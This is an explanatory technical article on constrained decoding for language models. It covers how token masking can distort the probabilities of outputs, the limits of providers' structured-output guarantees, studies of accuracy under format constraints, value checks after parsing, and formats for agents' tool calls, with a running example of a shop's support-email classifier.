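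Compilation adds a delay before the first token. Geng and colleagues measured median times of roughly 3.5 to 8 seconds for Outlines, and at most a few hundredths of a second for Guidance and llama.cpp, which work out their constraints during generation. Guidance also made generation faster, because it inserts text without running the model for each token where the schema allows only one continuation, such as a required field name. On schemas for function calls, this reduced the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds.

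Agents make precomputation harder because each request may come with a different set of tools, each with its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the stored masks for parts that several grammars share and builds the others only when generation reaches them. It also lets the model write free text until it produces a marker, such as the opening of a tool call, and only then applies the matching grammar. Compilation is more than six times as fast as in earlier engines.

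### How masking changes the choice

In the table above, every label was certain or nearly certain after one token. Masking can behave very differently when a permitted beginning usually leads to a forbidden word. Suppose a customer has no right to a refund, and the model would most likely reply "refuse", which isn't one of the shop's labels. Its reply starts with "ref" 90 percent of the time, and then continues with "use" 99 percent of the time and "und" 1 percent. The other 10 percent of replies start with "esc", and 90 percent of those go on to complete "escalate".

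The mask allows "esc" and also "ref", because "refund" begins with it. Neither probability changes, so the software draws "ref" 90 percent of the time. At the next step it has to block "use", which would spell "refuse", so only "und" is left. The shop issues a refund in 90 percent of runs, although the unconstrained model would have written "refund" in fewer than 1 percent.

A fairer procedure would ask how likely each label is given that the reply is valid:

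$$P(\text{refund} \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 0.09$$

By that calculation, the shop pays on 9 percent of emails and sends the other 91 percent to staff. Rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and retries until it produces a valid label, would give the same proportions but need about ten tries per email on average.

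Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect on Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time. Then they imposed a grammar that accepted any five-digit string starting with 1, but only one string starting with 0, which was 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30 percent, because whenever the model began with a zero, the mask forced it to add four more zeros.

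*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the finding to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by drafting tokens quickly and having the main model check them.

Park's grammar is artificial, and how much masking distorts the output depends on how often the model would have broken the format anyway. Let $v$ be the probability that the model would have produced a valid output for a given prompt. Masking never lowers the probability of any valid output, since each step divides by a total of at most 1, and neither does conditioning on validity. The two resulting distributions therefore share at least $v$ of their probability, and the probabilities they give any outcome differ by at most $1 - v$. For a model that follows the schema 95 percent of the time, that is 5 percentage points. In the "refuse" example, $v$ is only 0.099, so the bound allows the 81-point gap. Describing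 the format in the prompt and choosing labels that cover the likely answers raise $v$, which limits how much masking can distort the decision as well as helping the parser.

### Choosing tokens by their prospects

The distortion disappears if the engine replaces each 1 in the mask with a probability. Let $c(t)$ be the chance that the model, continuing freely after token $t$, would finish with a valid output. The correct probability for the next token is then

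$$p^{*}(t) = \frac{p(t)\,c(t)}{\sum_s p(s)\,c(s)}$$

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives an equivalent formula from Bayes' rule. Park and colleagues call $c$ the expected future grammaticality and call sampling from this distribution grammar-aligned decoding. Ordinary masking replaces every value of $c$ above zero with 1, so in the example it treats "ref", which has a 1 percent chance of a valid ending, and "esc", which has a 90 percent chance, as equally likely to end validly.

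The shop can calculate the answer directly for three labels by multiplying the probabilities of each label's tokens and comparing the products. A schema with a free-text note allows too many valid outputs for that, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally impractical.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns the values of $c$ from its previous runs. It starts with the ordinary mask, so $c$ is 1 for every permitted token. Suppose its first run on the email produces "refund". The algorithm works backwards through that run, finds that 99 percent of the probability after "ref" led to forbidden text, and lowers $c$ for "ref" to 0.01. In the next run the weights are $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ for "ref" and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for "esc", which gives "ref" a chance of about 8 percent. After a run through "esc" lowers $c$ for "esc" to 0.9, the chance of "ref" settles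 at the correct 9 percent.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge. It proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo instead, which approaches the right distribution through a series of random changes. An early version of *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length. The method in the published version (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) accepts some distortion in return for less computation.

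Another approach is to change the model. *GrammarRL* trains it with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs, so that the model adapts to the constraint. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) instead proposes a lightweight correction during decoding. Drawing thousands of samples is impractical for an application that needs one quick verdict per email, and for a small set of labels, better wording solves most of the problem. For example, a model that starts to write "refuse" can finish the word if it is among the permitted values.

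### Models that fill in several positions at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at each step, rather than writing from left to right. They choose the token for each position independently, so a separate mask for each position is not enough. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) illustrates this with two-character numbers. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so each mask must allow a decimal point, but two independent draws can then produce "..".

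The method computes, for each position and automaton state, the total probability of all the ways to reach a valid ending from there. It then draws tokens in proportion to these totals. The totals are practical to compute because positions are independent within a single diffusion step. In ordinary models, each token changes the probabilities of all later ones, which makes the same totals impractical to compute. The result is exact for each step but not for the whole series of steps, and the method covers finite automata but not context-free grammars.

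On a benchmark of function calls, the method raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9 to 71.5 percent when the model always took the most probable token. With random sampling, accuracy rose from 22.3 to 69.0 percent. Generation took less than 5 percent longer.

### What providers guarantee

When OpenAI launched strict enforcement, it reported that a new version of GPT-4o scored 93 percent on its benchmark of complex schemas with training alone and 100 percent with constrained decoding added. An older GPT-4 model scored below 40 percent.

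The 100 percent figure holds only if the compiled rules match the schema exactly, the mask follows those rules without error, and generation reaches the end marker. The output will then parse and match its schema, although the amount in it may still be wrong.

Masking ensures that the text so far can be completed, but the model may never complete it. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, including under JSON schemas, and that smaller models do so more often. In a text field with no maximum length, the repetition can continue until the reply reaches its token limit, which leaves the JSON unfinished. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude replies that stop at the limit from their format guarantees.

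Both also exempt safety refusals. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it in the reply's stop reason but still sends a success status code, so a program that checks only the status code may try to parse the refusal as JSON. Anthropic also lists an exception for capitalization, which may change in a permitted value, typically in the first letter of a word after a space. The reply doesn't include an error when this happens. At the support desk, a label such as "send to staff" could arrive as "send to Staff" and fail an exact comparison. Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing such values.

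The program still has to check why generation stopped. OpenAI's guide lists "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses" among the benefits, and Anthropic's makes a similar claim about retries, but the exemptions show that both claims are too strong.

The schema may also contain rules that the provider does not enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for these descriptions. As of October 2026, Anthropic supports fixed lists of values, required fields and simple patterns, but not recursive schemas, minimum and maximum numbers, or limits on string length. The shop therefore cannot use the schema to cap refunds at 200 dollars or prevent the overlong notes that Verma recorded. If a developer sends such a rule directly, the interface returns an error. Anthropic's software libraries can rewrite the schema into a supported form and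 validate the reply afterwards, but an overlong note would then be caught only after generation.

Size limits keep compilation manageable. Anthropic allows up to 20 strict tools per request, which are tools whose arguments must match a schema. Across all the strict schemas in a request, it allows up to 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, because the engine has to allow for outputs with and without it. Anthropic stops compilation after 180 seconds and keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. In 2024, OpenAI said a new schema typically caused a delay of under 10 seconds, while a complex one could take up to a minute.

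Google's *Structured outputs* guide for its Gemini models likewise describes replies that follow a supplied schema, which can include fixed lists of values and alternative structures. Google's limits on schema size are less definite. A user on its developer forum, in *Please document allowed schema complexity*, quotes a warning that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that finding the threshold takes trial and error.

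### Differences between engines

Geng and colleagues tested how far six engines fulfilled their promises in January 2025. They collected 9,558 schemas from real software and counted how many each engine accepted without an error and how many led to a valid output. The open engines ran with a small Llama model and had 40 seconds to compile each schema and 40 more to generate. These are the results for the simplest schemas, which describe function calls, and for a hard set from the code-sharing site GitHub:

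| Engine | Function calls: valid | Hard set: accepted | Hard set: valid | Hard set: valid share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 9% | 100% |

On function calls, the small model did almost as well without constrained decoding. On the hard set, OpenAI rejected nine schemas out of ten and produced valid output for all the rest. The open engines accepted many more but often failed to produce valid output. Timeouts caused most of Outlines' failures. OpenAI ran its own model, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. Gemini handled 86 percent of the function-call schemas and fewer than 1 percent of the hard set, but Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini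 API* later announced broader support.

A model may follow a rule that the engine ignored, so a valid output doesn't prove that the engine enforced every rule. Geng and colleagues therefore also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which contains valid and invalid examples for 45 groups of features. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in 3 groups, but let through at least one invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 groups and let through an invalid output in one.

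The shop sees a compilation error the first time it sends the schema, when a developer can still rewrite it. But if the engine silently ignores a rule, the developer may not notice until the model breaks it, perhaps months later, on a customer's email. Running an ordinary schema validator on each finished reply catches the violation before the program acts on it.

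## Valid output and correct output

An output is valid if it parses and matches its schema, and correct if its values are true or right for the task. Constrained decoding can enforce validity, but it can't ensure correctness, because a schema doesn't specify, for example, which customers deserve a refund.

Suppose a customer of the online shop writes, "The kettle I bought for 50 dollars arrived cracked. I'd like my money back." The shop owes this customer 50 dollars. The model's reply can combine the two properties in four ways:

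| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | `{"action": "refund", "amount": 50}` | `{"action": "refund", "amount": 500}` |
| **Invalid** | `Refund the customer 50 dollars.` | `The customer sounds happy. Close the ticket.` |

The parser rejects both replies in the bottom row, so the program can try again or pass the email to staff. The reply with 500 dollars raises no error, and the shop loses 450 dollars. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) counts such valid but wrong outputs separately and points out that retrying after a parse error does nothing about them. A team that monitors only parse failures may see fewer of them even as its payments become less accurate.

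Outputs can be valid far more often than they are correct. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on copying data from PDF documents into JSON. For tables of sports results, 27 of 30 outputs were valid, but only 12.5 percent of the fields passed the content check. The scoring explains part of this gap, because errors in the structure of a long nested list could fail the whole list even when most of its values were right.

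### When no label fits

A supplier sends an invoice to the support address by mistake. The schema permits only "refund", "escalate" and "close", none of which describes an invoice. Suppose the unconstrained model would write something like "This is an invoice" with probability 0.98, "refund" with 0.012, "escalate" with 0.006 and "close" with 0.002. The mask removes the sentence about the invoice and scales up the probabilities of the three labels, so the program receives "refund" in 60 percent of runs. The reply doesn't show that the label's original probability was about 1 percent.

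*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines the feasible mass, $\alpha$, as the probability of the permitted tokens before scaling, and measures the distortion at each step as $\log(1/\alpha)$. The distortion is 3.9 for the invoice, where $\alpha$ is 0.02, and 0.02 for an email where $\alpha$ is 0.98. A shop that runs its own inference server could record $\alpha$ and send staff the emails with a low $\alpha$. The signal is imperfect, since $\alpha$ also falls when the model would merely have started with a greeting or a capital letter.

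A forced choice does less damage when one of the permitted values has the right meaning, unlike in the invoice example. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked four small Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and permitted only alternatives such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". The models still chose a word with the right sentiment for 76 to 86 percent of reviews, compared with 82 to 95 percent without the block.

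The shop can add a fourth label, "none of these", with an instruction on when to use it and a branch that sends the email to staff. The schema makes the label available, but whether the model uses it depends on the model and the prompt, so the shop should test the program on emails that fit none of the other three labels. It should also count how often the label appears on ordinary emails, because each unnecessary use creates work for staff.

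Fields that hold values can also force a choice. If "amount" is a required number and the email doesn't mention one, the mask forces the model to produce a number anyway. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish between a field that holds a value, one that holds null (an explicit mark for "nothing here"), and one that is missing. They call it a hallucination when the model fills in a value that the document doesn't contain, and an omission when it leaves out one that the document does contain. Making "amount" optional prevents the forced number, but then the program can't tell whether the email had no amount or the model skipped the field. A required field that accepts null avoids this ambiguity because the model has to produce either a number or an explicit null.

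### Reasoning before the answer

Every token depends on the text before it, so the order of the fields matters. If "reason" comes before "action", the model can work through the email and then choose an action based on what it wrote. If "action" comes first, the model chooses immediately, and the reason can only justify a decision already made. An ordinary schema validator accepts both orders, because JSON doesn't require an object's fields to be in any order.

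Ray tested this on four small models. Their answers were correct 26.8 percent of the time with a schema that had only an answer field, and 36.5 percent of the time with one that had a short rationale and an answer. The comparison used only 20 examples per type of task, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The order of the fields matters less for models that produce hidden reasoning before the visible reply, since they have done most of their reasoning before they start the first field.

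### The 2024 dispute over quality

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that format restrictions make models reason worse. The study tested five models on three reasoning and four classification tasks, with answers in plain text, in a format requested by the prompt, and in JSON mode. On school mathematics, Llama 3 8B got 75 percent right in plain text and 49 percent when it had to use JSON with a given schema. Classification often improved with format restrictions, which Tam and colleagues attribute to the smaller set of possible answers.

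Field order caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. In a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reason. The differences were much smaller when Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's strict schema enforcement. Compared with plain text, its score fell 2.9 points on school mathematics and 1.1 on puzzles about swapped objects, and rose 3.0 on the letter puzzle.

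In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the Outlines library, published a reply by Kurt titled *Say What You Mean*. The company sells structured generation, but it released code to reproduce its results. Kurt showed that one of the JSON prompts for the letter puzzle told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing a schema. When Kurt gave Llama 3 8B a better prompt, it scored 73 percent on the puzzle without enforcement and 77 percent with it. In another run, on school mathematics, enforcement raised the score from 77 to 78 percent.

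Kurt also rescored stored plain-text replies from the original experiment. They scored 35 percent correct when parsed with a strict pattern, 57 percent with the second model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser, and 61 percent with a few looser patterns. The choice of parser changed the score by more than most of the disputed format effects did.

Nguyen and colleagues, in their earlier paper *Thinking Before Constraining*, found further faults in the 2024 prompts, including an instruction to choose one of "four" answers followed by a list of seven. The dylancastillo.co post *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* accepts .txt's criticism of the study but not the conclusion that enforcement is harmless.

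### Small models and large schemas

Ray's study, from May 2026, supports the view that enforcement can make answers worse. It gave 1,000 problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and compared JSON requested in the prompt with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer:

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100% |
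| Correct answer, even if malformed | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in usable form | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcement made every reply valid but did not produce any more usable answers. It replaced errors that a parser would have caught with wrong answers in valid JSON, which no parser can detect. SmolLM2 gained accuracy because its unenforced JSON was so poor, while both Qwen models lost accuracy.

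Ray then tested a tool call, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B had to fill in the details of a calendar appointment. All 200 outputs were valid in both modes, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5 percent without enforcement to 48 percent with it. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one case a user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

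Masking alone cannot explain this fall. If every free reply already matches the schema, a mask that permits all matching replies leaves the probabilities unchanged, so something else must have differed between the modes. The engine may have enforced a narrower format than the schema, for example with a fixed order of fields, or the validity check may have accepted code fences that the mask forbids. The prompts may also have differed, since the template that Ray prints doesn't list the field names, and the model would need those to match the schema every time. A developer who switched on enforcement in this system would have got the wrong appointments, which is a good reason to measure both modes on the same inputs before enforcing the schema, as Ray recommends.

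*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, September 2026) reports a more favourable result. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or writing function calls. Without constraints, 78.6 to 100 percent of each model's outputs were valid, and with either Outlines or XGrammar, all were. Content scores also rose, from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model under XGrammar. Some models had written the receipt's prices as text, and they gave the correct numbers when the mask forced them to write prices as numbers.

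The remaining errors were in meaning. One task required a web search and then an email, but the schema accepted a list with a single call, and the smallest Qwen model only ever produced the search. The Llama model produced both calls and received full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." With one run of 14 tasks per setting, each task is 7 percent of a model's score, so small differences between the models mean little.

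In *ExtractBench*, from February 2026, Ferguson and colleagues tested six models on 35 documents, using five schemas with 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, the models produced 107 valid outputs in 210 attempts. With the providers' structured output modes, they produced 77. Résumés accounted for 26 of the 30 lost outputs, because every provider rejected the résumé schema. For financial reports, which had the 369-field schema, no model produced a valid output either way.

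Where providers accepted the schema, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. GPT-5.2's share of correct fields rose from 6 to 51 percent on research papers, while GPT-5's fell from 87 to 70 percent on credit agreements. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that keeping to the grammar competes with attention to the document, but they also moved the schema out of the prompt, so their test can't establish this. The models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Providers still limit the size of schemas.

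### A proof that masking does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published *Constrained Decoding*, which contains a proof that masking cannot reduce accuracy under these assumptions:

- The prompt $x$ and the reasoning $R$ that precedes the answer are the same with and without the mask.
- There is one correct answer, a particular sequence of tokens $Y^*$, and only an exact match with it counts as correct. A right answer in an unreadable format therefore counts as wrong.
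- The constraint permits $Y^*$.
- At every step, at least one permitted token has a probability above zero.

The proof builds on the fact that masking never lowers the probability of a valid output. At each step $t$ along $Y^*$, the mask divides the token's probability by $Z_t$, the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is at most 1:

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^* \mid x, R)$$

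Here $P_C$ is the probability with the mask. Accuracy rises if the mask removes any probability along the way to the correct answer.

The theorem still allows masking to distort probabilities when a permitted beginning usually leads to a forbidden word. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces all eight three-digit strings of zeros and ones with equal probability, and a constraint permits only 001, 010 and 100. Masking raises 001 and 010 from 1/8 to 1/4 each, but 100 from 1/8 to 1/2. Every valid string becomes more likely, as the theorem requires, but 100 is now twice as likely as each of the others. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general rule that the odds between two valid outputs shift according to how much probability the mask removed while each was being generated.

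For the support desk, these unequal gains can be expensive. Take the earlier example of a customer who has no right to a refund, where the model would most likely write "refuse", which isn't a permitted label. Let "escalate" be the correct answer. The three ways of handling the email give these results:

| | "escalate" (correct) | "refund" (wrong) | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One free reply | 9% | 0.9% | 90.1% |
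| Masking | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Free replies, repeated until one is valid | 91% | 9% | 0% |

The theorem holds, since masking raises accuracy from 9 to 10 percent, but masking also raises the rate of wrong refunds from 0.9 to 90 percent. In the proof, an unreadable reply and a wrong refund both score zero. If an unreadable reply costs the shop 2 dollars of staff time and a wrong refund costs 50 dollars, masking raises the expected cost per email from about 2.25 dollars to 45. The proof also compares masking only with a single free reply, not with repeated tries, which do far better here.

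If the correct answer is "none of these" and the schema doesn't include that label, the third assumption fails and accuracy under masking is zero. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a related case, in which a program accepts JSON inside a code fence as correct but the mask blocks the fence. The constraint then excludes answers the program would have accepted, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The experiments cover eleven open models. Some of the reported gains only reflect more replies being parseable. On school mathematics in JSON, Gemma 2 9B rose from 0 to 86.7 percent, because only 0.2 percent of its unconstrained replies parsed. The results are more informative when the models reasoned in free text and gave only the final answer in JSON. On the letter puzzle, enforcing the format alone then changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of ten models. Llama 3 8B rose from 53.6 to 71 percent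 when the developer also put a fact about the task into the schema, that the answer must have exactly four letters. In one case a model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but it answered "oya" without the rule and "oyaa" with it.

### What the studies compare

Switching on structured output often changes the prompt, the room the model has to reason, and the tokens it may produce, all at once. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of masking, which restricts the tokens, by running six open models on the same prompts with and without masking. On average, accuracy fell by 3.9 points when the prompt requested a format, and by a further 1.6 points when masking enforced it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed it without masking.

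This small loss from masking doesn't contradict the theorem. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they counted correct answers even when the reply didn't match the format. Masking raised the share of valid replies from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, so it would probably have shown a gain under the theorem's stricter scoring. The stricter score is the relevant one when a program discards every malformed reply. If the program can read most malformed replies, masking is less useful.

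The theorem assumes that the reasoning is fixed, but the models in this study also wrote their reasoning inside the masked output, where the mask could change it. Under an enforced XML grammar, GPT-5.4 nano wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged, and got 29.5 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems right. The older GPT-5 nano got 86.7 percent with the same prompt and grammar. GPT-5.4 nano showed no such collapse with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON.

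Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, studied the room to reason. These are the results for GPT-4o mini on hard competition mathematics:

| How the model had to answer | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode without a schema | 51% | 436 |
| Long schema requested in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

In the forced function call, the model wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, the model made it in only 8 of 100 replies and got 57 percent right.

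Besides reasoning, the long schema has fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan tested whether the length of the instructions caused the loss by asking for the same content in ordinary prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 88.7 percent right with a simple prompt, 80.7 percent with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5 percent with the JSON schema. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that reached the length limit before giving an answer. GPT-4o mini still lost accuracy when Fan allowed it four times as many tokens.

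Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 and found no loss from JSON. The two studies used different problems and schemas, and Lee and colleagues' schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

Stronger models lose less accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent on the same problems in every format Fan tried. On the harder AIME competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91 percent, or 7 problems out of 133. Sorting support emails requires much less reasoning than either test, so a capable model with a small schema should lose little. Most of the evidence for real losses comes from small models, difficult problems and long schemas.

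### Reason freely, then constrain

Since most of the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, developers can separate the two. The simplest way is to have the model answer in free text, then make a second call that turns the answer into JSON under a mask. Lee and colleagues found that two calls significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Hidden reasoning before a single reply raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but lowered it in 11 of the 72 comparisons. Two calls use about twice as many tokens and add a delay.

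Fan had the models reason in prose and then, after a separator, restate the solution as JSON in the same reply. Haiku 4.5's score rose from 54.3 to 82 percent, compared with 89 percent for free text alone. GPT-4o mini's rose from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for free text alone.

*Thinking Before Constraining* describes a method called In-Writing, which also needs only one call. The engine lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the mask to the final answer:

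```
loop:
    t = draw(model(prompt + text))
    if t == END: stop
    text = text + t

answer = constrained(prompt + text, schema)
```

Nguyen and colleagues first started the mask at either an opening brace or the marker that ends a reply. But braces also occur in ordinary working, so the engine cut the reasoning short, which reduced accuracy on school mathematics by more than 30 percent. When only the end marker triggers the mask, the model finishes its reasoning first.

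Llama 3 8B answered 77.9 percent of school mathematics problems correctly with this method. Using a fixed phrase to find the answer in the same reasoning gave 66.2 percent, and using a second, larger model to extract it gave 74.7 percent. The final JSON added only 5 to 20 tokens.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* explains why a draft helps with masking as well as reasoning. After a draft that ends with "so this customer should get a refund of 50 dollars", the model gives the matching JSON a much higher probability, so the mask has less to remove. The draft can't help if the schema lacks a suitable label. The model must still output one of the three actions after a draft that ends with "this is an invoice".

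### Checking the values

A schema can describe the form of a value but usually not its relation to the rest of the shop's data. In Ray's calendar schema, a date is four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens, so "2026-02-31" is valid. A time of "99:99" is valid too, and a meeting can have any length from one minute upwards. A few lines of ordinary code can detect such values after parsing. For refunds, suppose the reply also contains an order number:

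```
order = find_order(reply.order_id)

if order is None:                    send_to_staff(email)
elif order.customer != email.sender: send_to_staff(email)
elif reply.amount <= 0:              send_to_staff(email)
elif reply.amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
                                     send_to_staff(email)
else:                                pay_back(order, reply.amount)
```

The first two checks confirm that the order exists and belongs to the person who sent the email. The others limit the refund to what the customer paid minus any earlier refunds, which prevents the 500-dollar refund for a 50-dollar kettle. If the email concerns several items, the program can add up the refunds for each and compare the sum with the total in the reply. If the shop only refunds the full price, it can remove "amount" from the schema and read the price from the order.

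Some wrong values fall within every permitted range. If a user asks for a 30-minute meeting and the model outputs 180 minutes, a range check may accept it, but a program that looks for each output number in the original request would flag the error. The same check raises a false alarm when someone writes "half an hour", but a member of staff can resolve that in a few seconds, which is less trouble than a wrong payment would cause.

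When a check fails, retrying until a reply passes is risky because it selects for amounts that pass the checks but may still be wrong. If the model misread the email and proposed 500 dollars, an error message that names the limit of 50 may lead it to propose 50, even if the customer only asked for a replacement lid. Sending the email to staff instead avoids this.

A range check cannot establish whether the kettle was cracked, and an attacker can choose a false value that passes every test. An incorrect "close" output has no number to check. Someone has to read a sample of the valid outputs to find such errors. If 3 percent of closed tickets are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them.

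## How agents' tool calls are written and parsed

Suppose the shop replaces its three-label program with an agent that can look up an order, check for earlier refunds and make a payment. The agent does each of these with a tool call. A model can only produce tokens, so the call is generated text like the rest of its reply. A parser has to recognize that text as a command before another component, the executor, can run the function.

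The application declares its tools, giving each one a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. These declarations go into the prompt along with the input, such as a customer's email. If the parser finds a tool call in the model's reply, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. A reply without a tool call usually ends the loop.

The parser may miss a tool call, so a customer who should get a refund sees a line of code and the refund is never issued. The parser may also mistake a mention of a call for a real one, for example when the model explains to a developer how the refund tool works. A tool-call format therefore has to distinguish calls from ordinary text and specify how the model writes the arguments.

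### One request in four formats

ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, popularized labelled lines of text. A common version looks like this:

```
Thought: The customer wants a refund, so I need the order.
Action: find_order
Action Input: 1182
```

The program searches the model's output for labels such as "Action" and "Action Input" with a regular expression, runs the tool and adds the result on a line that begins with "Observation:". This works with any model that can follow a prompt, and a developer can read the log without special software. But the labels are ordinary words, so parsing fails if the model puts "Action" in bold or writes "Action: none needed". The model may also continue past its own call and invent the tool's result, so programs usually stop generation at "Observation:". Labelled lines are also poorly suited to structured arguments.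 *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) calls it an anti-pattern to wrap structured data in an "Action Input" line.

Kutschka and Geiger trace the JSON function call to an interface that OpenAI released in 2023, and most providers have since adopted it:

```
{"name": "pay_back",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "1182", "amount": 50}}
```

JSON can hold lists and nested objects, every major programming language has a library for it, and a schema can describe the arguments. Without enforcement, a model can still make the usual JSON errors. Inside a JSON string, the model has to put a backslash before every quotation mark and write every line break as `\n`, so an argument that contains a whole email or program gives it many chances to make a mistake.

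Many model developers train their models to use a markup of their own. Here, words in square brackets stand in for the markers:

```
[call begins] pay_back
[argument order_id] 1182 [argument ends]
[argument amount] 50 [argument ends]
[call ends]
```

*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model that writes text and numbers exactly as they are between opening and closing markers, and uses JSON only for lists and objects. The model can therefore write an email into an argument without backslash escapes. But the markup doesn't show whether 1182 is a number or text, so the parser has to look up the type in the tool's schema. An argument that contains the closing marker can also end the call early.

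Some markers are reserved tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that the developer sets aside for structure. If a customer types the same characters in an email, a correctly configured server encodes them as ordinary tokens, so a parser can distinguish the two by reading token numbers but not by reading the decoded text. A parser that reads the text may not receive the markers at all, because servers often omit reserved tokens from the text they return. The template for new parsers in *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for the widely used inference server vLLM, therefore includes a step where the parser can turn off this omission.

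The model can also write a program as its action:

```
for order_id in ["1182", "1190"]:
    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.status == "returned":
        pay_back(order_id, order.paid)
```

One reply now contains a loop, a condition and up to four calls, and the program passes the order's price directly to the payment call without sending it back through the model. But a syntax error stops the whole program, and a run-time error can stop it after the first refund and before the second. The executor also has to run arbitrary code safely instead of only calling functions from a short list. Some models use Python's notation only to write a list of function calls, which a parser can read as data without running it.

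### Which format works best

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared JSON calls with short Python scripts on 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark of function calling. They tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models. A task counted as correct only if the model made every required call with the right arguments:

| Model | JSON calls | Python script |
|---|---|---|
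| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Average of all 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts as with JSON, but the average fell because the first three models in the table lost between 20 and 27 points. Those three wrote a backslash and the letter "n" where the script needed a line break, so Python rejected every script of more than one line. The prompt had warned against this. Without those three models, the averages are 78.0 percent for JSON and 82.3 percent for scripts. Patel and colleagues don't explain the error, but the models sent each script as a text argument inside an ordinary tool call, where line breaks must be escaped, and the three may have escaped them twice.

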